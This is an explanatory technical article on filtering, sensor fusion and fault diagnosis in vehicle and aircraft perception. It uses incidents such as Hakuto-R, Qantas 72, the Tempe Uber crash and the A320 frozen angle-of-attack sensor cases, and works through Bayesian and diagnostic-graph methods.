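The probability is reliable only if its assumptions hold. The filter in *The Integrated Probabilistic Data Association Filter Adapted to Lie Groups* (2021) raises the probability that a track is real when more measurements fall near the predicted position than false ones alone would explain, but it assumes that false measurements are independent and evenly spread. A worn detector violates both assumptions. If a false detection has a 50% chance of repeating, the second detection in the example should raise the probability from 48% to only 62%, whereas software that assumes independence would report 98.8% and confirm the track.

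### Rejecting measurements far from the prediction

To decide whether a detection is close enough to the prediction to belong to a track, the tracker uses a gate, which rejects measurements that are too far away. If ν is the difference between the measured and predicted positions and S is its expected covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

If the errors follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. For two coordinates, the limit on d² that accepts a share P of correct measurements is −2 ln(1 − P) (*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, 2025). To accept 99% of them, the limit is 9.21.

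The tracker predicts that the cluster will be at 58 m in the next sweep. Suppose the expected error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m along the road and 0.1 m across it. A detection 0.3 m farther than predicted and 0.1 m to the side gives d² = 1.5² + 1² = 3.25, so it passes. A detection 0.7 m farther than predicted gives at least 12.25 and fails.

A correct measurement can fail the test because its timestamp is wrong. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* warns that delay can cause a filter to reject otherwise accurate data, particularly from cameras, whose processing time varies. At 20 m/s, a timestamp error of 50 ms shifts the cluster by 1 m, which gives d² = 25.

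Developers can also make a gate too strict by tuning it on the measurements it accepted. With a 95% gate and two coordinates, the average d² of accepted measurements is 1.685 instead of 2, because the gate has removed the largest errors. A developer who concluded from this that S was too large and reduced it to match would reject 8% of correct measurements instead of 5%.

A gate becomes dangerous when the filter is more certain of its prediction than it should be, because it then rejects the measurements that could correct it. *Image-Domain Tilt Constrained Distributed Fusion for Maneuvering UAV Tracking* (2026), which tracks drones with several cameras, counters this in two ways. It has a soft limit and a hard limit, and a measurement between them still counts but has less influence on the estimate. It also increases the uncertainty of the predicted position with the time Δt since the last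 valid measurement:

σ = κ(|v|Δt + ½|a|Δt²)

Here v and a are the object's speed and acceleration, and κ is a constant. With κ = 0.1, a constant speed of 20 m/s and no other source of error, σ grows from 0.2 m after 0.1 s to 1 m after 0.5 s. A detection 0.7 m from the prediction would therefore fail at 0.1 s but pass at 0.5 s. The wider gate also lets in more false detections.

### Hakuto-R

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander, Hakuto-R, because of a filter of this kind. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 km on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. On the way to its landing site, it passed over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater, and its measured altitude rose sharply because the ground dropped away.

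According to SpaceNews, the laser rangefinder had until then agreed with the altitude that the lander calculated from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The sudden gap was larger than the software allowed, so the software classified the reading as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned for touchdown, but it was still about 5 km above the surface when its estimated altitude reached zero. It kept sinking slowly until it ran out of fuel, then fell and hit the Moon at more than 100 m/s.

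ispace has not explained why the final error was 5 km when the cliff was only 3 km high. Inertial estimates drift without correction, which may account for some of the difference.

Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the filter was meant "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". But inertial sensors track the lander's own motion and provide no information about the shape of the ground. If the software had assigned its altitude prediction a standard deviation of 100 m, for example, a 3 km jump would have given d² = 900, compared with a 99% limit of 6.63 for one coordinate. The standard deviation would have had to be nearly 1.2 km for the filter to accept the jump. With a terrain map, the software could have predicted the jump without such a wide gate.

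The original landing site was Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. ispace changed it after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Mehta adds in *Moon Monday #129* that the company chose the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch.

Repeated rejection should have raised suspicion. A 99% gate rejects one correct measurement in 100, so if errors are independent, the chance of rejecting five correct measurements in a row is one in ten billion. Such a run means that the sensor, the prediction or the assumed uncertainty is wrong, though it doesn't show which. For spacecraft navigation filters, NASA (2020) recommends letting operators override an automatic rejection test by command, keeping a backup trajectory that measurements have not altered, and providing a way to reset the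 filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate.

Trusting the rangefinder unconditionally would not have been safe either. ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025 because its laser rangefinder was late in delivering valid measurements, according to ispace (2025). The company thinks the instrument probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025) reports that the software corrections made after the first mission worked.

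### Qantas flight 72

On Qantas flight 72, a filter made the opposite error and accepted false data. The Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when it suddenly pitched nose-down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, traces the event to one of the three units that supplied air data. This unit sent brief false values, or spikes, for the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

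The flight computers normally used the average of two of the three angle-of-attack values. If either of the two differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last valid average for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. The first spike was too short to cause a rejection. The ATSB explains that another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, and for that one sample the computers used the current values without comparing them with the median. They averaged a false 50.6 degrees with a correct 2.3 and got about 26 degrees, which triggered the stall protection.

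The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. It was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm. A simple rule requiring repeated detections would not have solved the problem, because about ten consecutive samples were wrong. Simulations showed that the second spike lasted at least 0.4 seconds after the hold ended, and the computers checked the data every 0.04 seconds.

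### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was going about 71 km/h, almost the same speed as the car in the running example. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. Full braking as late as 2.1 seconds before impact would have stopped the car in time, so the system had about 3.5 seconds to recognise the danger.

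It continued to track her until the crash but kept changing her classification.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
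| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It usually treated her as stationary, but when a classification lasted long enough, it assigned her a typical goal for that class, such as driving along the lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far into the lane for that to work.

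At this point the system detected an emergency, which its developers defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the delay, the system was supposed to verify the hazard while the human operator took control, but it did not alert her. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up only about a second before the impact.

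When the delay ended, the system could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Its design did not allow maximum braking when that would only reduce the severity of a crash. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, but the car hit her at 63 km/h.

The loss of her motion history probably mattered more than the one-second delay. With deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. Braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the car's speed by less than 4 m/s. This would have made the impact less severe, but the system would have had to predict her path earlier to stop in time.

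Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also gradually removed the delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false hazards, which suggests that the delay had not been necessary to prevent such braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman as a pedestrian when she was 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and braked in time. The developers already knew the details of this crash, so the simulation is weaker evidence of how the software would handle an unfamiliar one.

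## Comparing sensors that work on different principles

Some false detections persist and move just as a real object would, so checking their duration and motion cannot expose them. A sensor that works on a different principle may reveal the error, because what causes it in one sensor often does not affect the other. A worn lidar detector, for example, does not produce radar echoes.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

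Odds express a probability as a ratio. A 5% chance that the cluster is real equals odds of 1 to 19, because for every such cluster that is real, 19 are not. Bayes' rule updates the odds when new evidence arrives:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if real) / P(evidence if not real)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the object is real than if it is not.

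In the running example, the odds start at 1 to 19, when only the lidar has reported the cluster. Radar then reports an object at the same place, but the camera reports nothing. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

| Evidence | Probability if real | Probability if not real | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Chance that the object is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar cluster only | | | | 0.053 | 5% |
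| Radar reports an object | 60% | 2% | 30 | 1.58 | 61% |
| Camera reports nothing | 30% | 98% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 33% |

The order of the last two rows doesn't affect the final result. Together, the radar's detection and the camera's failure to detect the object multiply the odds that it is real by 9.2, so it is still far more likely to be real than it was before the software checked those two sensors.

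The starting figure of 5% is much lower than the 98.8% from the track calculation after two detections, because that calculation assumed that false detections do not repeat. The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With the same evidence, a starting figure of 1% would give 8.5%, and one of 20% would give 70%. A developer could set different starting figures for a motorway where lorries often shed tyres and for a street lined with reflective glass.

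The radar echo also has to come from the same object as the lidar cluster. Radar measures angles coarsely, so the software must accept an echo anywhere within some area around the cluster. If doubling the length and width of that area raises the chance of an accidental match from 2% to about 8%, radar's likelihood ratio falls from 30 to 7.5. A match then raises the chance that the object is real to only 28%, instead of 61%.

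### When silence counts as evidence

In the table, the camera misses 30% of real objects. That rate is too low for a strip of dark rubber that covers 28 by 6 pixels. The lack of a camera detection should count as evidence against the object only to the extent that the camera was likely to detect it at that distance and in that light.

| What the camera is looking for | Chance of silence if the object is real | Chance that the object is real, after radar and camera |
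|---|---|---|
| A large, pale box in daylight | 5% | 7% |
| An average object, as in the example | 30% | 33% |
| A strip of tyre at 60 m in daylight | 80% | 56% |
| The same strip at night, beyond the headlamps | 98% | 61% |

In the last row, the camera detects nothing 98% of the time whether or not there is a tyre. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the result is the same as if the car had no camera. The checks on visibility and lens condition are useful here because the software can use them to judge how much to infer from an empty picture.

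The camera's failure to detect an object becomes stronger evidence against it as the car approaches. At 40 m, the strip is 42 pixels wide, and the camera might miss it only 40% of the time. If the camera still detects nothing, the chance that the object is real falls from 56% to 39%. The software should replace the likelihood ratio from 60 m with the one from 40 m, not multiply by both. A camera that missed the tyre at 60 m for lack of contrast will probably miss it at 58 m for the same reason, so the second non-detection adds little evidence.

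A wooden board returns almost no radar echo, so the lack of an echo is only weak evidence that there is no board in the lane. It is much stronger evidence that there is no stopped car.

### Independence and common-cause failure

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the sensors are conditionally independent. Among false lidar clusters, a camera detection must not make a radar detection more likely, and whatever caused the lidar's error must not also affect the radar. The same must hold among real objects.

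Steam rising from a manhole could violate this assumption. The plume can return a compact group of lidar points, and the iron cover below it can return a strong radar echo from the same place. Suppose one false lidar cluster in five comes from a steaming manhole, and radar reports an object at half of these. For the other false clusters, the rate remains 2%. The overall chance of a radar report when there is no obstacle is then

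0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%

Radar's likelihood ratio drops from 30 to 5.2. A radar detection then raises the chance that the object is real from 5% to 21%, and the lack of a camera detection lowers it to 8%. Software that ignored the shared cause would calculate 33% from the same evidence. If a map shows a manhole at that spot and the camera image shows steam, the relevant rate is 50% and radar's ratio is only 1.2, so its agreement with the lidar is almost no evidence that the object is real.

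This is an example of common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent sensors wrong together. It limits the benefit of adding sensors. If three sensors each give a false report 1% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together once in a million cases. If a tenth of those errors come from a cause that affects all three, they will be wrong together about once in 1,000 cases. Adding a fourth sensor with the same weakness would barely change that figure.

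Sensors that use different physics share fewer causes of error, but they still share some. A camera and a lidar may depend on the same power supply, clock or mounting bracket, and spray from a lorry can cover both. Their software can share a weakness too. If both detectors were trained on recordings in which nobody had labelled tyre debris, both may miss a strip of tyre that is visible in the raw data.

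Comparing sensors reveals only the errors they do not share. In *Clustering and Anomaly Detection in Embedding Spaces*, Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch (2024) looked for sensor errors without knowing the true positions of objects. They took the differences between camera and laser-scanner estimates of the same objects in the nuScenes dataset, compressed each series of differences with an autoencoder, and looked for unusual series. If both sensors placed a vehicle 1 m too far away, the difference would be zero and the method would miss the error.

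### Majority voting

A simpler way to combine sensors is to count votes. Satcom Guru (2019), a website by the avionics engineer Peter Lemme, explains the usual reasoning in aviation. With two sensors, a disagreement shows that one has failed, and the computer can switch off the function that depends on them. To keep the function running, the computer needs a third sensor to break the tie.

The table shows the effect of different voting rules when each sensor misses 10% of real objects, gives a false report 1% of the time, and makes its errors independently of the other sensors.

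| Rule for accepting an object | Real objects missed | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 1% | 2% |
| Both of two sensors | 19% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors | 2.8% | 0.03% |

Requiring two out of three sensors to agree is a good compromise under these assumptions. But if a tenth of the false reports come from a cause common to all three sensors, the rule accepts false reports 0.12% of the time, four times as often as it would without the common cause.

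Voting also gives every sensor the same weight in all conditions. In the running example, lidar and radar outvote the camera two to one, so the software would confirm an object that has a 33% chance of being real. At night, a camera and a radar that could not have detected a wooden board would outvote the lidar that detected it.

### The Perpignan crash

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, in southern France, killing all seven people on board. According to *Information Sheet I*, a synopsis by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, the crew were checking the aircraft's systems before its return to its owner, Air New Zealand, at the end of a lease.

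The A320 measures its angle of attack with three vanes that turn with the airflow. The aircraft heats the vanes but not the insides of the sensors, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Albright (2016), who reproduces findings from the BEA's final report, writes that workers rinsed the fuselage three days before the flight without protecting the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze while the aircraft cruised at about 32,000 feet. Within two minutes, both vanes had stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, which are normal values for cruising flight.

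The monitoring system did not warn the crew because the two sensors had stuck at almost the same time and angle. Sensor 3 still worked, and Lemme cites the crash as a case in which two failed sensors outvoted a good one.

About 40 minutes later, the crew improvised a test of the automatic protection against stalling. The Airbus manual specified an altitude of 14,000 feet, but they were at about 3,000. They let the aircraft slow down and waited for the protection to activate, but it could not while the two vanes were frozen. At 99 knots, sensor 3 triggered the stall warning. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser to its full nose-up position, and the crew lost control when they applied full thrust. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first warning. The BEA attributed the crash to the crew's loss of control during an improvised test in which the blocked sensors had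 disabled the protection, so the failed vote was only part of the cause.

A check that used different physics did expose the fault. In steady flight, lift equals weight, so one computer could estimate the aircraft's weight from its speed and angle of attack. Another calculated the weight by subtracting the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The frozen vanes made the first estimate wrong, and a message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it.

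The same principle shows how implausible the frozen readings became. Lift is proportional to the square of the speed, multiplied by a coefficient that rises with the angle of attack. In the 35 seconds before the stall warning, the aircraft slowed from 136 to 99 knots and lost only about 90 feet. It needed a lift coefficient about (136/99)², or 1.9, times as high to stay nearly level, so its angle of attack must have increased. The two vanes agreed, but they did not move during that time, so they could not both have been right.

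### The same failure in 2014

Six years later, the same failure occurred on an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German air accident investigators, the flight computers compared each sensor's angle of attack with the mean of all three and rejected any that differed by more than a set limit. Unless they had rejected sensor 1 or 2, they used only those two for further calculations.

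When two of the three sensors agree on a wrong value, the correct one always reaches this rule's limit first. For example, if the readings are 4.5, 4.5 and 1.5 degrees and 1.5 is correct, the mean is 3.5. The correct reading is then 2 degrees from the mean, while the wrong ones are only 1 degree from it.

Sensors 1 and 2 froze as the A321 climbed out of Bilbao on 5 November 2014. The angle at which the stall protection activates decreases as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, this limit fell to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the frozen value the computers were using. The computers then pushed the nose down, although there was no risk of a stall. The aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet a minute, and the captain had to pull the control stick fully back to stop the descent. About a minute after the pilots disengaged the autopilot, the computers rejected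 sensor 3, the only one working.

The frozen sensors in Perpignan hid a real danger, while those over Spain falsely indicated one. Technicians on the ground worked out what had happened from the three sensor readings and suggested that the crew switch off one of the affected air data units. Switching it off disabled the protection and restored normal control almost an hour after the dive.

The sensors' manufacturer examined all three with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defects that would explain the blockage. In *Navigation* (2015), EASA, the European regulator, ordered the replacement of certain angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family.

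Lemme argues that checking each sensor on its own is more effective than adding another one. His main examples are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor triggered an automatic system that pushed the nose down. He argues that the computers on the first plane could have detected the sensor's large, constant error during the take-off run, and that those on the second could have declared the sensor faulty within seconds because its reading changed so fast. A third sensor might add little if the computers made such checks, and Lemme warns that without them it could even make the system less available and more complex.

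### Comparing object lists on a test car

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) used a Volkswagen ID.3 to test software that compares the objects detected by a camera-based model with those detected by a lidar-based one. The software compares only objects within a "Safe Zone" around the car, because the sensors have different ranges and fields of view and comparing everything in view would cause many unimportant alarms. It calculates the zone from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size.

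For each object in the zone, the software compares the two models' estimates of its class, distance and dimensions. If the differences exceed limits set by a hazard analysis, the software raises a safety flag. The design requires a majority of independent models to confirm an object before the software merges their results, but the test car had only two models, so both had to confirm it. A disagreement showed that something was wrong but not which model was at fault.

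In a car park, the team placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the test vehicle's path. The camera model classified the box as a truck, while the lidar model assigned no class to its sparse points. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the software detected the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was reasonable, since the box was a real obstacle, but the monitor stopped the car because the models disagreed, without having identified the box.

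The comparison would work less well for the strip of tyre. If the lidar model had no suitable class for the cluster and left it out of its list, neither list would contain an object and the monitor would find no disagreement. Timing could also be a problem, because the car needs 33 m to brake and another 6 m for processing and brake delay. If the monitor's zone ended at 33 m, it would detect the mismatch 6 m too late.

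Aslam and colleagues propose a second way to handle objects that the trained models do not recognise. A separate anomaly monitor would switch the car to simpler software, which groups lidar points by distance and fits basic shapes to them without a trained model. This software could keep an unclassified cluster. In the test, the anomaly monitor used only the camera. It flagged a person lying on the ground, and the car stopped. After the team retrained the perception model on that recording, the model recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised a flag. The second test used much the same scene, so it provides little evidence of how the model would handle other unusual postures.

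The team tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the simpler software. They also did not measure how often the comparison causes a needless stop or misses a hazard, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

### The dispute over sensor choice

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's robotaxis also use lidar and radar. Elon Musk argued in 2025 that extra sensors make a car less safe, because when lidar or radar readings conflict with the cameras, the software has to choose which to use. *L'approche hétérodoxe d'Elon Musk en matière de robotaxis mise à l'épreuve* reports that Tesla also promotes the lower production cost of the Cybercab, its camera-only robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals.

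The ambiguity is a problem when developers do not know a sensor's error rates. Suppose they assume that radar reports an object at 2% of false lidar clusters, but the true figure is 20% because the route has many metal covers and bridges. After radar reports an object, the software would calculate a 61% chance that it is real, when the correct figure is 14%, and the car might brake unnecessarily. Combining data can also make a trained model worse. In the DriveOSS tests, adding camera images to lidar data reduced one network's ability to detect anomalies.

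Removing a sensor does not remove the uncertainty, however. In the running example, a camera-only car would drive on because it would never receive the conflicting lidar and radar reports. That is correct if the cluster is a ghost but dangerous if it is a tyre. Leaving out lidar and radar has the same effect as trusting the camera in every such disagreement. If the car keeps them and its software has accurate error rates, the software can ignore an uninformative report by giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. An extra sensor then cannot make the software's decisions worse on average, although it still adds cost and processing time.

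Some of the best evidence for Tesla's approach is that its cars can operate without a driver. *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (Eastland, 2026), a Chinese commentary critical of the company, counts about 20 Tesla robotaxis running without a safety driver in Austin in June 2026. It also quotes executives of rival Chinese carmakers praising Tesla's driver-assistance system, including one who said no Chinese company was in the same class. This shows that cameras can support impressive driving, but neither the praise nor such a small fleet is a measure of safety.

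Eastland puts Waymo's commercial fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in 11 US cities. Each sixth-generation Waymo vehicle has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, compared with eight cameras on a Tesla. Eastland attributes Tesla's slow progress to regulators' doubts about camera-only driving. The fleet sizes alone cannot establish this, because Waymo also relies on detailed maps and Tesla does not. Waymo has also been reducing its hardware, and its sixth generation has 16 fewer cameras and one fewer lidar than the previous one.

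Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued in August 2026 that a camera-only system could at best "approximately match" a human driver, according to TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can't support fully autonomous driving systems*. He accepts that people can drive using only their eyes. Dolgov has a commercial interest in arguing against camera-only systems, as Musk does in arguing for them.

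In October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin service from 10 pm to 11 pm, still an hour earlier than when the service began in June 2025. Lambert quotes Musk as explaining that the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lidar would help in the dark, but detecting a kitten would still not be easy. With beams 0.2 degrees apart, a kitten 30 cm long and 15 cm high would return only about three to six points at 30 m.

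More direct evidence may come from the US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA asks about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of camera-only detection. The letter does not describe the document's contents, and the title alone is weak evidence. NHTSA also asks for any tests in reduced visibility from before or after Tesla switched to cameras alone in 2021, and for comparisons between versions of the system. These records could show how similar cars performed with and without radar, although Tesla also changed the driving software over those years.

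## Tracing a disagreement to the faulty part

A disagreement between sensors, like the one that stopped Aslam and colleagues' test car, does not show which sensor is wrong. Fault identification means working out which component is at fault. In the running example, the car will drive on if it attributes the disagreement to the lidar and radar, but brake if it attributes it to the camera.

### From failed checks to suspects

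Consistency-based diagnosis, a general method for tracing a disagreement to the faulty part, dates from 1987. That year, Raymond Reiter published a logical theory of it, and Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams described a program that used it to find faults in digital circuits. The method requires only a description of how each part behaves when it works, not a list of known faults.

Every check relies on certain parts. If the check fails, at least one of those parts is faulty, and the set of them is called a conflict. A diagnosis is a set of parts that includes at least one from every conflict, so faults in those parts would explain every failed check. The diagnosis is minimal if removing any part would leave a failed check unexplained.

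In the running example, the lidar and radar report an object at 60 m, but the camera does not. Calibration here means the camera's stored angle, which the software uses to find the right patch of the image.

| Check | Result | Parts that cannot all be working |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar against camera | Fails | Lidar, camera, calibration |
| Radar against camera | Fails | Radar, camera, calibration |
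| Lidar against radar | Passes | No conflict |

There are three minimal diagnoses: the camera is faulty, the calibration is faulty, or the lidar and radar are both faulty. A fault in either the camera or the calibration could explain both conflicts, because each appears in both. A faulty lidar alone could not, because the radar would still conflict with the camera.

More checks can shorten the list of possibly faulty parts. General Motors' patented alignment check, for example, could test the calibration. If the check passes, and would have caught any relevant misalignment, only the camera and the lidar–radar pair remain. Although a failed check always identifies possibly faulty parts, passing one rules out a part only if the check would have caught the fault. De Kleer and Williams's program also chose the next measurement by calculating which one should reduce the uncertainty most.

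Choosing the diagnosis with the fewest faulty parts, here the camera or the calibration, works when faults are rare and independent. It would have failed on the Airbus A321 over Spain in 2014, where angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 had frozen at similar values and sensor 3 was correct. Sensor 3 disagreed with each of the others, so the minimal diagnoses were sensor 3 alone, or sensors 1 and 2 together. The rule would have blamed sensor 3, when ice had disabled the other two at once.

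Checking each sensor separately avoids this problem. In the Perpignan crash, vanes 1 and 2 stayed still as the aircraft slowed, although working vanes would have moved. If the speed readings were right, each vane failed a check that involved no other angle-of-attack sensor, so the only remaining minimal diagnosis is that both were stuck.

### Whether the sensor ought to have seen the object

All three diagnoses of the cluster involve a faulty part of the car, but every part may be working. A working camera can miss a strip of dark rubber on dark asphalt. The method fails here because the lidar–camera check assumes that the camera should have detected any object the lidar detected, and the table omits this assumption.

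The remedy is to list such assumptions alongside the parts and let the method reject them too. Both failed checks assume that the object was visible to the camera. The lidar–camera check also assumes that the lidar's echo was not an artefact, and the radar–camera check assumes the same of the radar's echo. With these three assumptions added, there are seven minimal explanations instead of three:

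| Explanation | What it means for the cluster |
|---|---|
| Camera fault | The object is real and the camera is defective |
| Calibration fault | The object is real, but the software searched the wrong patch of the picture |
| Object hard for the camera to see | The object is real and nothing is broken |
| Lidar and radar both wrong (four combinations) | There is no object, and each sensor has either a defect or an artefact |

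The software needs probabilities like those used to weigh the sensors against each other to find the most likely explanation, because counting explanations doesn't show which one that is. According to the earlier figure, a working camera misses the strip of tyre 80% of the time at 60 m in daylight. A camera defect is far rarer, so poor visibility is a much better explanation for why the camera missed the strip.

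The same reasoning helps to decide whether to run a check at all. If fog has cut the visible range to 30 m, the camera's failure to report an object at 60 m is normal, and the software should not record it as a failed check. Otherwise, bad weather and dark objects will cause most of the faults in the car's log. If a fleet logged 100 camera disagreements over small dark objects and a defective camera caused only one of them, a workshop that replaced the camera each time would discard 99 working cameras.

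### Diagnostic graphs

De Kleer and Williams's program needed a model that could predict how the whole system should behave. Such a model is hard to supply for a neural network that detects objects in images. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) instead treat each piece of software as a black box and check only its output.

Antonante and colleagues arrange the checks in a diagnostic graph. Some nodes are failure modes, which are specific ways a module or its output can be wrong, such as the camera's output omitting an object. Other nodes are tests, and a line joins each test to every failure mode that could make it fail. A third group of nodes holds background knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong. One round of test results is called a syndrome, and the task is to infer from it which failure modes are active. They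 do this in three ways.

The deterministic method looks for the smallest set of active failure modes that explains the failed tests and satisfies the background rules. This is consistency-based diagnosis with a preference for fewer faults. The tested version ignored passed tests completely, because two detectors can make the same mistake and agree.

The probabilistic method looks for the most probable combination of failures, and allows for tests that are themselves unreliable. For each failure mode i, a test has a probability d_i of noticing the failure when it is present and a probability a_i of a false alarm when it is absent. The chance that the test passes is then

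P(pass) = Π (1 − d_i) × Π (1 − a_i)

where the first product covers the failures that are present and the second covers those that are absent.

Suppose the camera is wrong about the patch of road at 60 m in 5% of cases, and the lidar and radar in 2% each. Let d be 90% and a be 1% throughout. If only the camera is wrong, the lidar–camera test passes with probability 0.1 × 0.99, or 9.9%, so it fails 90.1% of the time. The table applies the formula to all three tests in the running example, where two failed and one passed.

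| Explanation | Probability before the tests | Chance of these three results | Probability after the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the camera is wrong | 4.8% | 80% | 98.5% |
| Nothing is wrong, and both failed tests are false alarms | 91.2% | 0.04% | 0.9% |
| Only the lidar and radar are wrong | 0.04% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% |
| Any other combination | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

The result is less decisive than it looks because the formula treats two errors as easier to notice than one. It therefore gives the lidar–radar test only a 1% chance of passing when both sensors are wrong. But a steaming manhole could cause errors in both sensors at the same spot, and they would then agree. If such a shared cause occurred 0.4% of the time and the test always passed when it did, the probability that the lidar and radar were both wrong would rise to about 8%. A developer can add to the graph only the shared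 causes they have thought of.

"The camera is wrong" also means only that the camera's output is wrong here, whatever the cause. A missed object counts as a camera failure whether the lens was cracked or the rubber was too dark. This is often enough for driving, since the car mainly has to identify which report to disregard, but a mechanic would also need the cause.

The third method is a graph neural network. Each test node starts with the test's result, and each failure mode node starts with how often that failure occurred in the training data. Neighbouring nodes exchange lists of numbers for several rounds, and a final layer labels each failure mode as active or inactive. The network learns these steps from examples with known faults, so nobody has to specify how the tests behave, but those examples need to resemble the faults it will be used to diagnose.

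### How many faults the tests can tell apart

Some combinations of faults produce the same test results, so no algorithm can tell them apart with certainty. A graph is κ-diagnosable if its test results are always enough to identify the active failures when there are at most κ of them.

The idea comes from work in the 1960s on computers whose processors test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) illustrates it with five processors in a ring, each of which tests the next. A working processor gives a correct verdict, while a faulty one may give any verdict. If only processor 1 is faulty, processor 5 reports the fault, and processors 2, 3 and 4 pass the processors they test. The fault is then clear, whatever verdict processor 1 gives.

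If two processors are faulty, the ring's test results may not show which two. Suppose processor 5 reports processor 1 as faulty, processor 2 reports processor 3 as faulty, and every other test passes. Processors 1 and 3 may be faulty, in which case both reports are correct. But the same results could occur if processors 1 and 2 are faulty, with processor 1 wrongly passing processor 2 and processor 2 wrongly reporting processor 3.

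The theory requires at least 2κ + 1 processors to identify κ faults, so that the working ones are in the majority, and each processor must have at least κ others testing it. The tests must also link the processors widely enough. Five processors would be enough for two faults, but each would need two others testing it, and in the ring only one neighbour does. Adding a sensor to a car therefore helps less if the software compares it with only one of the others.

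Antonante, Spivak and Carlone later extended the approach to tests across time, such as checking that a detected object hasn't moved impossibly far since the last frame. They proved that adding tests to a graph can never reduce the number of faults it can identify. The proof covers the worst case under the theory's assumptions about the tests, so an unreliable extra test may not improve a practical algorithm.

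For the driving software that Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone studied, the limit depended on what they assumed about the tests:

- If a test fails whenever any failure it covers is present, the graph can identify up to five active failures.
- If a test may also pass when all the failures it covers are present, the limit is three.
- If a test may pass whenever any failure is present, the limit is zero.

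These limits apply to the number of active failure modes, not the number of faulty sensors. If the camera misses an object, at least two failure modes are active, one for the camera's output and one for the module that produced it. If the merged list also omits the object, the total is at least four, which exceeds the limit of three. The deterministic method in the experiments used the weakest assumption, so its answers could be correct but were not guaranteed to be.

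### Results in a driving simulator

Antonante and colleagues tested the three methods in 2022 on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. The simulated car had a 128-beam lidar, a forward radar and a forward camera for detecting obstacles. It drove through ten scenarios at different times of day and in different weather. The hazards included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys in the road.

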